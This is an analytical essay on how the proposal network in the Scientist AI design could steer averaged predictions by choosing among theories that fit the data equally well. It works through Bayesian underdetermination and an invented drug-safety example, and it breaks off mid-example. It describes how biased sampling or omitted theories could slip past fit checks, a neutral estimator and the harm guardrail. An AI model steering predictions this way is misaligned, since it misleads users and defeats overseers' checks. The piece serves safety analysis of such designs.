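# How a network that proposes theories could steer predictions by choosing among theories that fit the data equally well

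## What it means for theories to fit the data equally well

In some proposed AI systems, a neural network generates theories, which are candidate explanations of the available data, and another component averages their predictions. The Scientist AI design, a proposal for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, works roughly like this. Averaging protects against reliance on one wrong explanation, and designers can add a test that rejects theories that fit the data poorly. But many theories can explain the same data equally well and still predict different results if somebody acts. Even if all the theories the network offers fit equally well, its choice among them can still do harm, because it can change the averaged prediction and people may act on that prediction. No trained network is known to have done this on purpose. The possibility follows from the arithmetic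 of probability, and philosophers of science described most of the ideas behind it decades before anyone proposed such a network.

### Bayes' rule and what cancels in it

A theory, in the sense used here, is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations and to the results of actions. Often it is a causal model. Write $T_1, \dots, T_n$ for the theories under consideration and $D$ for the data. The prior $P(T_i)$ is the weight of a theory before the data come in. The likelihood $P(D \mid T_i)$ is the probability the theory gives to the data actually observed, and it is the usual measure of fit. The posterior $P(T_i \mid D)$ is the weight of the theory afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write it with an integral over a continuous parameter; for a finite list of theories it reads

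$$P(T_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T_i)\,P(T_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid T_j)\,P(T_j)}$$

The denominator is the same for every theory and only makes the weights add up to one. To predict a new outcome $y$, one averages the theories' predictions, each weighted by its posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_i P(y \mid T_i)\,P(T_i \mid D)$$

Sosa and colleagues attach one condition to this formula, that new and old data are independent of each other once the theory is given.

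Two theories are observationally equivalent when they give the same probability to every observation in some stated set. An equivalence class is a group of theories that are all equivalent to one another in this sense. Take two members of a class, $T_a$ and $T_b$, and suppose the stated set covers the data. Both then have the same likelihood, $L$, and

$$\frac{P(T_a \mid D)}{P(T_b \mid D)} = \frac{L\,P(T_a)}{L\,P(T_b)} = \frac{P(T_a)}{P(T_b)}$$

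The data have dropped out. Whatever preference there was between the two theories beforehand, exactly that preference remains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, which would have cost $12. One orange with eight apples fits the total exactly, and so do two with six, three with four, and four with two. If a shopkeeper thought one orange was twice as likely as four before she saw the total, she should still think so afterward.

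More data of the same kind do not help to choose among theories that fit the data equally well. *Are We Typical?* (2007), a paper on testing physical theories, notes that the exact choice of priors stops mattering when there can be an arbitrarily large number of identical trials. In a textbook case from Sosa and colleagues, measurements scatter with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and the prior for that mean also has variance 1. After 99 measurements, the prior contributes one hundredth of the estimate. But the prior's influence shrinks this way only if the rival values of the mean give different probabilities to the measurements. Suppose the mean is a sum of two unknown quantities, $\alpha + \beta$, and the result of some action depends on $\alpha$ alone. A million measurements determine the sum closely, but they don't change the relative plausibilities of the different ways to split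 it, so the predicted result of the action still depends on the prior.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) describes a model with eight parameters for four observations. After a change of variables, the likelihood depends only on the identified parameter, and given that parameter, the data do not update the distribution of the rest. The target odds ratio depends on both identified and non-identified quantities, so the result depends partly on a component of the prior that the data cannot update.

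The same split appears when one sums over theories. Group them into equivalence classes $C$, and the posterior predictive becomes

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_C P(C \mid D) \sum_{T \in C} P(T \mid C)\,P(y \mid T)$$

Data shift weight between classes through $P(C \mid D)$, but the shares within a class, $P(T \mid C)$, come from the prior alone. If the proposal network, which generates the theories, fills each class according to its own tendencies instead of these shares, the inner sum changes. A fit check, meaning any test that looks only at how well each proposed theory explains the data, cannot detect this change, because every theory in a class gets the same score.

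### Three degrees of equivalence

Whether two theories fit equally well depends on which observations are meant. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes data equivalence from the much stronger relation of empirical equivalence, in which two theories share every consequence that can be stated in purely observational vocabulary. He holds that one can always produce a data-equivalent rival to an accepted theory, but that there is no reason to regard the rival as equally well supported.

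The weakest degree of equal fit is agreement on the data gathered so far. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Curves that agree at every measured point can be any distance apart elsewhere. Theories that agree only on the existing data can likewise disagree about the effects of an action and about tomorrow's routine observations. Philosophers call this problem transient because further evidence may distinguish between the theories, but someone who has to decide today doesn't yet have that evidence.

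Agreement on all possible observations sounds as if it should settle everything. Whether it does depends on whether the set includes the results of actions. Suppose that time spent on violent video games correlates with aggression in the playground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the familiar explanations: the games make children aggressive, or aggressive children seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying or neglect, produces both. Let $g$ stand for gaming and $a$ for aggression, and let the stated set be every possible passive observation of these two variables. Any joint distribution factors in both directions:

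$$P(g)\,P(a \mid g) = P(a)\,P(g \mid a)$$

A theory in which gaming leads to aggression can therefore match the records exactly as well as one in which aggression leads to gaming, however many children researchers watch. But the first theory predicts that playgrounds would become calmer if the games were taken away, while the second predicts no change. An experiment might distinguish the two, as might records of other things, such as which habit appeared earlier in each child's life, but the theories will always be equivalent relative to the stated set.

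If the set also contains the outcome of every action anyone could take, theories that fit it cannot, by definition, disagree about the observable effects of an action. In *Pursuit of Truth*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gives an example that he credits to Poincaré. One theory has infinite space and rigid bodies. The other has a finite spherical space in which bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from the centre. No one could tell which theory is true by travelling with a measuring rod. Philosophers disagree about whether such pairs are rivals at all. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) reserves the word "under-determination" for theories that are empirically equivalent but theoretically inequivalent, which excludes mere rewordings. In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) discuss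 treating the supposed competitors as formulations of one theory, and cite one argument that this response is presumptively always appropriate and another that it never is. The dispute hardly matters here, because a network that preferred the theory with shrinking bodies would word its answers differently but make the same predictions about what anyone will see.

Theories can also fit the data equally well when their predictions differ by too little to measure. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (Pitts, 2011) compares Maxwell's electromagnetism, in which the photon has no mass, with Proca's, in which it has some. Proca's is an infinite family of theories, one for each value of the mass, and their predictions approach Maxwell's as the mass approaches zero. A better measurement can rule out heavier photons, but lighter ones will always remain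 possible. Pitts calls this underdetermination permanent, and points out that nobody can dismiss the theories as different wordings of the same theory, because they are not exactly equivalent.

Here the likelihoods nearly cancel, but the small differences that remain can add up. If every observation favours one theory over another by a factor of 1.001, a thousand observations favour it by about 2.7 and ten thousand by about 22,000. A check that accumulates evidence over a large data set will find such a difference, but one that only tests whether each theory clears a threshold may miss it.

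Whether approximately equivalent theories can disagree about an action again depends on what they approximately agree about. In Pitts's case, they approximately agree about experiments, so their disagreement over any given experiment is negligible if the mass is small enough. Approximate agreement on passive data doesn't guarantee this. If one of the video-game theories is changed slightly, so that it fits almost as well as the other, the two still disagree about a ban nearly as much as before. Machine-learning researchers use the term Rashomon set for models that are equivalent only in this loose sense, with accuracy within a stated tolerance of a reference model's.

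### What the philosophers' arguments establish

Philosophers call this underdetermination, the idea that evidence may be insufficient to settle what one should believe. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement in the early twentieth century, arguing that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. According to Duhem, this result showed that something was wrong in the system of assumptions behind the prediction, but not which assumption, and determined physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result. Astronomers faced the same problem when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's theory, assumed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They also assumed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain deviations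 in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet existed.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He wrote that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that one can hold any of them true "come what may" by making drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. In practice, people prefer simple theories and change their existing beliefs as little as possible. In Bayesian terms, these preferences belong to the prior. A network that is free to write its own background assumptions could therefore keep a favoured claim in every theory it proposes without fitting the data any worse.

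Theories that fit the data equally well may still deserve different weights. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that Quine's claim is defensible as a description of what people are psychologically able to do, but that nobody has given a convincing argument that keeping any hypothesis whatever is always rational. The encyclopedia defends Quine on the grounds that the principles of good reasoning are themselves open to revision. This defense is weaker for an engineered system because its builders can fix a prior in advance, though it is hard to make sure the network's output respects that prior.

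Some equivalent rivals are easy to construct. André Kukla proposed taking any theory $T$ and forming the theory that the world behaves according to $T$ when observed and in some incompatible way otherwise. The philosopher Kyle Stanford dismisses such constructions as versions of Descartes's evil demon, which raises a doubt about all knowledge and no special problem for science. That seems right as philosophy of science. But a theory that matches $T$ on all past data and departs from it only when somebody takes a particular action would pass a test of fit as well as $T$ does. The only reason to reject it is its low prior probability, which a system that tests only fit doesn't consider.

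The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* recounts Bas van Fraassen's classic example of equivalent theories, in which Newton's physics is combined with different claims about the constant velocity of the universe as a whole. The predictions are the same whichever velocity one chooses. Van Fraassen also holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories and need not aim at true ones. In the rough version that the entry quotes, a theory is empirically adequate if what it says about "observable things and events in the world" is true. Hricko argues for a narrower requirement, covering only the phenomena that people do observe, in the past, present or future. The entry says it is a mistake to think, as many readers do, that van Fraassen derives his view of science's aim from the existence of equivalent theories. The only connection is that an equivalent rival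 does not threaten this aim, since a theory stays empirically adequate whether or not it has one.

On either reading, adequacy requires far more than a good fit to existing data, and no finite test can show that a theory meets the standard. Adequacy also concerns only events that actually happen, so it doesn't cover the outcomes of actions nobody takes. This limit matters more for decisions than for science, because a decision compares options, most of which nobody will take. For example, if regulators reject a drug because a theory exaggerates its danger, the theory may agree with everything that ever happens and still have caused a bad decision.

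Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made the best-known attack on the idea of empirical equivalence in 1991. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022), a set of seminar slides on their paper, lists three premises: what counts as observable changes with science and its instruments, theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and those assumptions also change. Any verdict that two theories are equivalent therefore depends on the current state of knowledge, and later knowledge may overturn it. This gives some long-run hope for a network that chooses among equivalent theories, because a new instrument or experiment can distinguish between them and expose a poor choice. The standard reply, which also applies to a network, is that underdetermination persists as long as a theory always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time.

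They also argue that even if two theories are equivalent, they need not be equally credible. Continental drift implies that climates have changed all over the Earth and that old rocks are magnetized in a different direction from recent ones. Evidence from the rocks supports drift, and through drift it supports the claim about climate, which by itself implies nothing about rocks. A theory can therefore gain support from evidence it does not predict. A Bayesian can count the rocks as data, in which case two theories that handle them differently were never equivalent on the full data, or can let background knowledge about rocks shape the prior. So there can be good reasons to prefer one theory in a class of equivalent ones, but a check that only measures fit with a fixed data set does not use them.

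John Earman, who was sympathetic to Bayesian methods, argued that this dismissal came too quickly. He showed that even in the long run those methods have trouble with hypotheses stated in a richer language than the evidence. Claims about what an action would cause seem to be such a case when all the evidence comes from observation without intervention, though this is an inference from Earman's argument and not a claim he made. Many philosophers remain unmoved by the mere possibility of rival theories. Philip Kitcher wanted critics to produce a rival explanation before he would consider whether it was serious. A network built to generate alternative theories routinely produces the rivals Kitcher asked for.

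Stanford's own argument concerns theories that nobody has proposed. As mechanics moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, Newton's and then today's, the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories. Scientists had "genuinely failed to conceive" of these alternatives, rather than considering and rejecting them. Stanford infers that present theories probably have unconceived rivals too, though he concedes that history is fallible evidence for this, not proof. In an average over theories, the sum in Bayes' rule includes only theories that somebody or something has proposed, so a missing theory has zero weight however well it would have fitted the data. *Are We Typical?* notes that if the list of theories is incomplete, the calculated probabilities are relative, not absolute. The history cannot show that the omissions favour any particular conclusion, and they might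 have no common direction.

### Steering

When the evidence doesn't determine which theory to accept, something else can settle which one prevails. Sociologists of science have often said that scientists' interests do so, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly objects that this underdetermination alone doesn't show what settles the choice. Likewise, if many theories fit a network's data equally well, its choice among them could be biased, but the number of theories isn't evidence that it is.

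Steering, then, is a systematic shift of predictions towards some outcome, caused by which theories the network samples or reports. Within one class it has a simple expression. Let $q(T)$ be the share of the network's proposals from class $C$ that go to theory $T$. The shift in the probability of an outcome $y$ is

$$\sum_{T \in C} \left[\,q(T) - P(T \mid C)\,\right] P(y \mid T)$$

An honest sampler that draws only a few theories also deviates from the prior's shares, but its errors fall on both sides of zero and shrink as it draws more. Steering pushes in the same direction however many theories the network draws. The definition measures steering against the prior share $P(T \mid C)$, so where people haven't agreed on a prior, they can show that two networks favor different theories but not which network is biased.

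The definition doesn't require a goal. Quine thought that people prefer the revision that disturbs their beliefs least, and the scientists Stanford described left out theories that had not occurred to them. Neither group had to intend to affect a prediction. A network that learns from human writing could pick up similar gaps. Suppose that medical texts describe how a drug can help at greater length than how it can harm. A network trained on them might then propose more theories of benefit than the prior warrants, each fitting the trial data perfectly, and the averaged prediction would make the drug look safer than it should.

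## Where a network chooses theories in the Scientist AI design

Suppose a drug company runs a two-year trial and no patient suffers liver damage. A doctor wants to know how likely damage is for someone who takes the drug for ten years. Two theories fit the trial equally well. Under the clearance theory, the body disposes of the drug's by-products, and 1% of long-term patients suffer damage. Under the accumulation theory, the by-products build up harmlessly for several years and then injure 40% of long-term patients. This invented example can be used to trace the Scientist AI design from data to answer. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have described the design several times since February 2025, and the versions differ in how freely the proposal network can choose between theories like these.

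### The 2025 version

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. The inference machine takes a question as a pair $(X, Y)$ and returns the probability of $Y$ given $X$. Here $X$ is the condition that a patient takes the drug for ten years, and $Y$ is the statement that the patient's liver suffers damage.

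The theories consist of statements in natural language or a formal one. Their weights follow Bayes' rule, with a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If the accumulation theory takes three more bits than the clearance theory, its prior is one eighth as large. The likelihoods are equal, so if these are the only two theories, the posterior gives them one ninth and eight ninths, and the correct answer to the doctor is

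$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times 1\% + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 40\% \approx 5.3\%$$

A real problem has far too many possible theories to list, so the world model samples them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects with probability proportional to a given score. Here the score is the prior times the likelihood, so a perfectly trained world model would generate the clearance theory eight times as often as the accumulation theory. Its samples then become synthetic training data for a second neural network, the inference machine, which learns to give the averaged answer directly. The sampled theories therefore affect the answer through this training, before the doctor asks the question.

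In this version, a theory's weight is how often the world model samples it. The inference machine would learn to answer 1% if the world model never sampled the accumulation theory, and 20.5% if it sampled both theories equally often.

Training discourages such errors because the score includes the prior, so wrong shares raise the training loss, but only for theories that come up during training. Bengio and colleagues admit that a sampler can miss a whole region of good theories. They compare it to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The person can measure the height of any spot they visit and guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues would give the system all existing human theories as hypotheses to evaluate.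 This would help the doctor if some toxicologist had already proposed accumulation, but it wouldn't help with theories that nobody has conceived of, which were the ones that worried Kyle Stanford. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have tried these sampling methods only on theories in narrow domains, short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

The likelihoods are uncertain too. A theory usually covers only some aspects of the world, and so do the data, so calculating how probable a theory makes the data means summing over everything that neither mentions. Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine itself may have to estimate this sum. They expect it to underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation, and they see a benefit in this, because it explains why a system with limited computing power would use chemistry for large molecules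 instead of the equations of quantum physics. But it also means that two theories with equal exact likelihoods may not receive equal scores. The accumulation theory could lose weight just because it requires a laborious simulation of liver chemistry. Circularity is another risk, though Bengio and colleagues do not discuss it. The inference machine learns from the theories that the world model samples, and then helps to score theories for the world model. If the world model has rarely sampled a theory, the inference machine has had little training on it, and its score may be inaccurate as a result.

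### The argument from a unique answer

In the section of their 2025 paper on preventing hidden agency, Bengio and colleagues warn that "multiple equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes". If two answers satisfied the training objective equally well, a network with a hidden goal could give whichever answer furthered that goal without scoring worse in training. To prevent this, they propose a training objective with exactly one solution, so that only one probability is correct for each question.

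The exception they discuss comes from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X, Y)}{P(X)}$$

If $X$ has probability zero, then so does $X$ together with $Y$, and the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. This would happen if the doctor asked what to expect given that a patient in the trial had suffered liver damage when, according to the data, none did. The Scientist AI paper compares this to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and proposes making sure that questions are consistent, both internally and with what the system has learned.

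A consistent question has one correct answer even when two theories fit the data equally well. For the doctor's original question, that answer is 5.3%, and both theories contribute to it. Bengio and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that when two explanations are equally good and only one predicts harm, the system should estimate the overall probability of harm instead of arbitrarily picking one explanation. Even unlimited training would leave the answer to a contradictory question open, but further training should correct a network that wrongly answers 1% to the doctor's question.

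The unique-solution argument holds for a fully trained system. But real networks are only approximately trained, as the authors acknowledge, and a network that falls short of the optimum can still choose among theories that fit the data equally well. Checking questions for consistency does not prevent this, because the doctor's question passes the check. People also can't compare the network's answer with the correct one, because they would have to calculate the posterior average over all theories, which is what they need the network to estimate.

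The answer is also unique only for a given prior. The accumulation theory is three bits longer in one language but might be shorter in another, such as one with a single word for the build-up of toxins. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it.

They also respond to some researchers' worry that a theory could fit the data and encode a hidden goal. They argue that the goal would take extra bits to write, and ten extra bits would divide the theory's prior by 1,024. This is a reasonable answer to worries about what a theory contains, but a network can also steer predictions by choosing among theories that contain no hidden goal. Neither theory about the drug contains a goal, and if a sampler omits one of them, the other gets no longer, so its prior doesn't fall.

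### A neutral estimator and a free generator

The March 2026 version renames the parts. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from Bengio's research organization LawZero, describe a generator, which explores hypotheses and produces reasoning, and an estimator, which supplies probabilities. They claim that "only the estimator of conditional probabilities must be a paragon of neutrality". The generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, they say, as long as the system can evaluate them neutrally. They cite the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. They also compare the generator to the police and the estimator to a court.

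The claim holds for false statements. If the generator produces the false statement that the drug's by-products evaporate through the skin, a good estimator will give it a low probability, so it will hardly affect the answer. The claim is much weaker for omissions. A verifier in a proof system needs only one valid proof, and if the prover withholds it, the result is safe because the verifier still hasn't accepted anything false. But an average depends on everything that ought to be in it. If the generator never produces a statement about accumulation, the average may come out too low even though the estimator gives the right probability to every statement it receives, and none of those probabilities will show that anything is missing.

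The comparison with a court has the same weakness. A judge who weighs each exhibit fairly can still convict an innocent person if the police never mention the witness who confirms the alibi. To prevent this, courts let the defense call its own witnesses instead of relying on the judge's neutrality, and many require the prosecution to disclose what it knows. The overview does not include a similar opponent for the generator.

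Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories are equally consistent with all past observations, the system should average them and not seek a new experiment to decide between them. That is the right rule once both theories are present. But they also have the generator direct attention to relevant features of the world, and they want predictions to be made through the explicit causal structure it helps to build. They expect this to make hidden goals in the estimator easier to discover, and it may well do so. It also makes the generator's omissions matter more, because the prediction depends more heavily on what the generator supplies.

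The claim that only the estimator must be neutral can still hold if the estimator has already taken accumulation into account and would give 5.3% whether or not accumulation is mentioned. In that case, nothing the generator leaves out can change the answer. The claim is therefore safest where the estimator depends least on the generator. The paper that followed in June lets us state this condition exactly.

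### The Explainer and its averaging rule

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The doctor's question now passes through three stages.

The first stage prepares the data. It records the trial's measurements as facts. If the company announced that the drug is safe, this stage records only that the company said so, with the source and date. The Predictor later estimates whether the announcement is true. The Scientist AI proposal calls this step contextualization and specifies what it must achieve, but doesn't yet provide an algorithm.

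In the second stage, the Predictor $Q$ estimates the posterior probability $P_n$ after $n$ observations. Training never selects $Q$ for the effects of its answers. $Q$ can answer the doctor directly, which the paper compares to fast, intuitive thinking, or it can use the Explainer. Definition 4.3 describes the Explainer as a trained generative model that samples a small set of statements relevant to explaining the question, optionally with a structure that links them. The statements are latent, meaning that their truth is not in the data. Under this definition, the Explainer only proposes the statements, and "their truth values are sampled from the Predictor $Q$ itself".

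In the 2025 design, how often the world model sampled a whole theory served directly as that theory's weight. Now the Explainer proposes a statement, such as "the by-products build up in the liver", and $Q$ determines how much weight to give to its being true or false. If the Explainer mentions accumulation in every sample, that does not make accumulation more probable.

Remark 4.4 describes the averaging. The Explainer can sample several sets of statements, $Q$ evaluates the truth values in each, and the system returns the averaged probability. Bengio and colleagues give no formula, but the plainest reading is as follows. Write $x$ for the conditions in the question and $y$ for the answer. Let $Z$ be one set of statements, and let $z$ run over the possible combinations of true and false for the statements in it. The set contributes, on average,

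$$m_Z = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

If the Explainer proposes the set $Z$ with probability $e(Z)$, the average over many samples approaches

$$\sum_Z e(Z)\,m_Z$$

Neither the definition nor the remark gives the sets any weights, and neither corrects for how often the Explainer proposes each one. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each sample by the probability it should have had divided by the probability with which the sampler chose it. Here it isn't clear what the target probability would be. A theory's sampling frequency should match its posterior probability, but there is no correct frequency for raising a topic. The paper requires only that the statements be relevant and does not define relevance further.

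If $Q$'s answers obey the rules of probability, the result stays the same however biased the Explainer is about which topics to raise. By the law of total probability, $m_Z$ then equals $Q(y \mid x)$ for every set $Z$, so $e(Z)$ drops out of the average. The March overview's claim holds under exactly this condition.

But the Explainer exists because $Q$ does not fully satisfy the condition. Bengio and colleagues describe the network's direct answers as potentially incoherent, and hope that averaging over explanations will make them more coherent. To see what incoherence can do, suppose first that the Explainer raises the statement that by-products build up. $Q$ gives this a probability of one ninth. It answers 40% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false, and the average is the correct 5.3%. Now suppose that the Explainer instead raises the statement that the body clears the by-products.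 $Q$ correctly gives this eight ninths, and answers 1% if it is true. If it is false, the by-products must be building up and the answer should again be 40%. But the network fails to make this connection and answers 6%. The average is then

$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times 1\% + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 6\% \approx 1.6\%$$

If the Explainer always raised clearance, the doctor would get an estimate of 1.6%, and drawing more samples would not correct it. This could happen even if $Q$ had no preference about the drug. $Q$'s errors could be spread evenly in both directions, and the average would still be biased if the Explainer tended to raise topics on which $Q$ errs towards safety. The estimator needs $Q$ to be coherent, which is a stronger requirement than neutrality.

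The Explainer need not have a preference either. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested training the system to look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its answer. In the example, bringing up clearance leaves answers of 1% or 6%, both close to certainty, while bringing up accumulation leaves a 1-in-9 chance that the answer is 40%. A rule that favored the least remaining uncertainty would choose clearance, which gives the wrong result. The 2026 paper does not say that its Explainer would follow such a rule, but the example shows that an ordinary technical choice about relevance could have this effect.

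### What limits the Explainer, and what does not

Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem. They argue that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must make the probabilities of its statements inconsistent, which the training loss penalizes. This penalty would work against the 6% answer if training ever compared it with the 40% answer. But the penalty as they describe it applies only to statements the Explainer has made, so if the Explainer never mentions accumulation, there may be no 40% answer to compare. A loss that covered every relation among all possible statements would remove the problem, since its only minimum would be a coherent $Q$. But there are far too many statements to check, so training has to sample them, and the Explainer does some of the sampling.

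The other half of Remark 4.4 concerns the Explainer's role in training. The Explainer proposes statements that might explain the data, $Q$ assigns them probabilities, and the resulting corrections teach $Q$ about things nobody has observed. The authors say that the Explainer saves computation and is not an independent source of truth. Still, what $Q$ learns about the unobserved world depends partly on which topics the Explainer's statements cover. The analogy with proof systems also fails here, because a verifier's rules are fixed before the prover begins. $Q$ could still learn about accumulation indirectly, from what it has learned about other drugs and from the shared meanings of words, and the authors rely heavily on this kind of generalization.

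Requirement 4.6 restricts the Explainer more directly. If a question involves a record of somebody asserting a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its statements. For example, if the doctor's question mentions the company's announcement, the Explainer must include the statement that the drug is safe, and $Q$ cannot treat the announcement as a mere fact about what companies say. If the question also mentioned a toxicologist's warning about accumulation, the Explainer would have to include the claim about accumulation too. But the requirement covers only claims that the question involves, so it does not force the Explainer to include a rival theory that appears elsewhere in the data, or one that nobody has stated.

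The same paper turns the unique answer of 2025 into a requirement that the training loss have $P_n$ as its only minimum. It also requires every causal model to have a prior above zero, so no theory is missing from the ideal posterior. It acknowledges that some causal models will be impossible to tell apart. In its example, one model has an object's mass in kilograms determine its mass in pounds, while another reverses the arrow. This pair is harmless because nobody can change the kilograms without changing the pounds. The two theories about video games and aggression also differ in the direction of an arrow, but they predict different effects from a ban.

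### What the paper guarantees about things nobody observes

The paper's accuracy guarantees depend on whether the data settle a statement's truth. Proposition 4.16 covers observable statements whose truth can be deduced from the data. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor can be made to sort these into true, false and unknown as the ideal posterior would. Bengio and colleagues say that most statements fall outside this result. The doctor's question falls outside it because nobody can deduce ten-year outcomes from a two-year trial. So does any question about whether the company's managers privately believed their announcement. The paper classes intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so people can at most infer how probable they are.

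Claim 4.18 covers such cases in a roundabout way. Even if nobody can ever observe whether the managers were sincere, the posterior probability that they were is a definite number, fixed by the prior and the data. A statement that this number lies between two bounds is therefore either true or false. Suppose $Q$ is usually within some margin $\delta$ of the posterior. Then

$$Q(y \mid x) \in (\ell + \delta,\; h - \delta) \;\Rightarrow\; P_n(y \mid x) \in (\ell, h)$$

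except with a small probability. With a margin of two percentage points, an answer of 5.3% to the doctor would support the conclusion that the posterior lies between 3% and 8%.

A Predictor that satisfied Claim 4.18 perfectly would agree with the posterior, but the posterior may itself be far from the truth. In the doctor's case, the posterior depends on a difference of three bits between two descriptions. The Predictor's answer would accurately reflect that difference, but the doctor could not learn from it whether the by-products really build up.

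The claim is also less secure than a theorem. The paper reserves the word "claim" for conclusions that rest partly on informal argument, and this one depends on Assumption 4.13, that $Q$ converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. The paper defines $Q(y \mid x)$ as the full prediction, which includes the average over the Explainer's statements when the system uses an Explainer. A lasting bias from the Explainer on common questions would therefore contradict the assumption, so the paper assumes that there is no such bias rather than proving it. Even if the assumption holds, $Q$ could still be wrong on a small share of questions, which could include the ones that matter most.

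### The released answer

In the third stage, a layer of ordinary code determines whether the doctor sees the number. It uses $Q$ as a guardrail to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, compared with releasing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system returns "noprediction". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives the example of someone who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. $Q$ estimates a 55% chance that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

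LawZero introduces the Explainer there as the part that explains the Predictor's outputs, but in the paper the Explainer's statements can also help produce those outputs.

The same is true of the numbers the guardrail uses. Suppose the designers have listed serious injuries from medicines among the harms, and the system is about to tell the doctor 1.6%. Whether this answer would lead to injuries depends largely on whether the by-products build up. If the Explainer includes accumulation in its theories when the guardrail checks the answer, the guardrail may block it. If the Explainer leaves accumulation out again, $Q$ may assign a low probability to harm from the drug, and therefore to harm from reassuring the doctor about it.

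## How the choice of theory changes a prediction and a decision

In the liver example, a network changed the doctor's answer through the theories it sampled or the topics it raised. How far a network can move a prediction this way depends on the weight of a class of equivalent theories and on how widely those theories disagree about the question.

### The largest possible shift

Let $\mu_C$ be the honest average within class $C$, which weights each theory's prediction by its share of the class's prior. The honest prediction is then $\sum_C P(C \mid D)\,\mu_C$, where $P(C \mid D)$ is proportional to the class's total prior times the likelihood that its theories share. A fit check can detect when a network draws too many theories from a class that fits poorly, but it can't detect wrong proportions within a class. It can also miss a wrong balance between two classes that fit about equally well.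 We assume here that the network weights the classes correctly.

Now let the network replace the honest shares inside one class with its own. The class average becomes a different average of the same predictions, so it must still lie between the lowest of them, $\ell_C$, and the highest, $h_C$. The resulting shift $s_C$ in the overall prediction obeys

$$-P(C \mid D)\,(\mu_C - \ell_C) \;\le\; s_C \;\le\; P(C \mid D)\,(h_C - \mu_C)$$

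The network reaches the upper limit if it proposes only the theory with the highest prediction, and the lower limit if it proposes only the one with the lowest. The gap $h_C - \ell_C$ is the prediction range of the class. Suppose a class has 30% of the posterior, its theories predict between 0.2 and 0.7, and the honest average is 0.6. The network can then raise the overall prediction by at most 0.03 or lower it by at most 0.12. It has more room to push a prediction away from the theories that the prior favors than towards them. If the network shifts the prediction in the same direction in several classes, the shifts add up.

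More data can raise these limits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that the posterior converges to the true theory as independent observations accumulate, if the true theory has a nonzero prior and no two theories define the same probability distribution over observations. Equivalent theories violate the last condition, so the posterior can then converge only to the class that contains the true theory. As $P(C \mid D)$ approaches 1 for that class, the network can move the overall prediction across the class's whole range.

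The weights between classes can also be wrong even if the network samples perfectly. Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, study how proteins and genes influence one another in cells. Statisticians usually model these influences as linear with independent errors, but the real influences are nonlinear, and the proteins and genes often share hidden causes. Li and colleagues note that with enough data, Bayesian inference under such a model still becomes certain of one equivalence class, which may be wrong.

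### An exposure and an illness

Suppose half of a population has some exposure, $A$, such as taking a dietary supplement, and half has an illness, $B$. The illness occurs in 80% of people with the exposure and 20% of people without it. The supplement might make people ill (the forward theory, "$A$ causes $B$"), or people might take it because they are ill (the reverse theory, "$B$ causes $A$").

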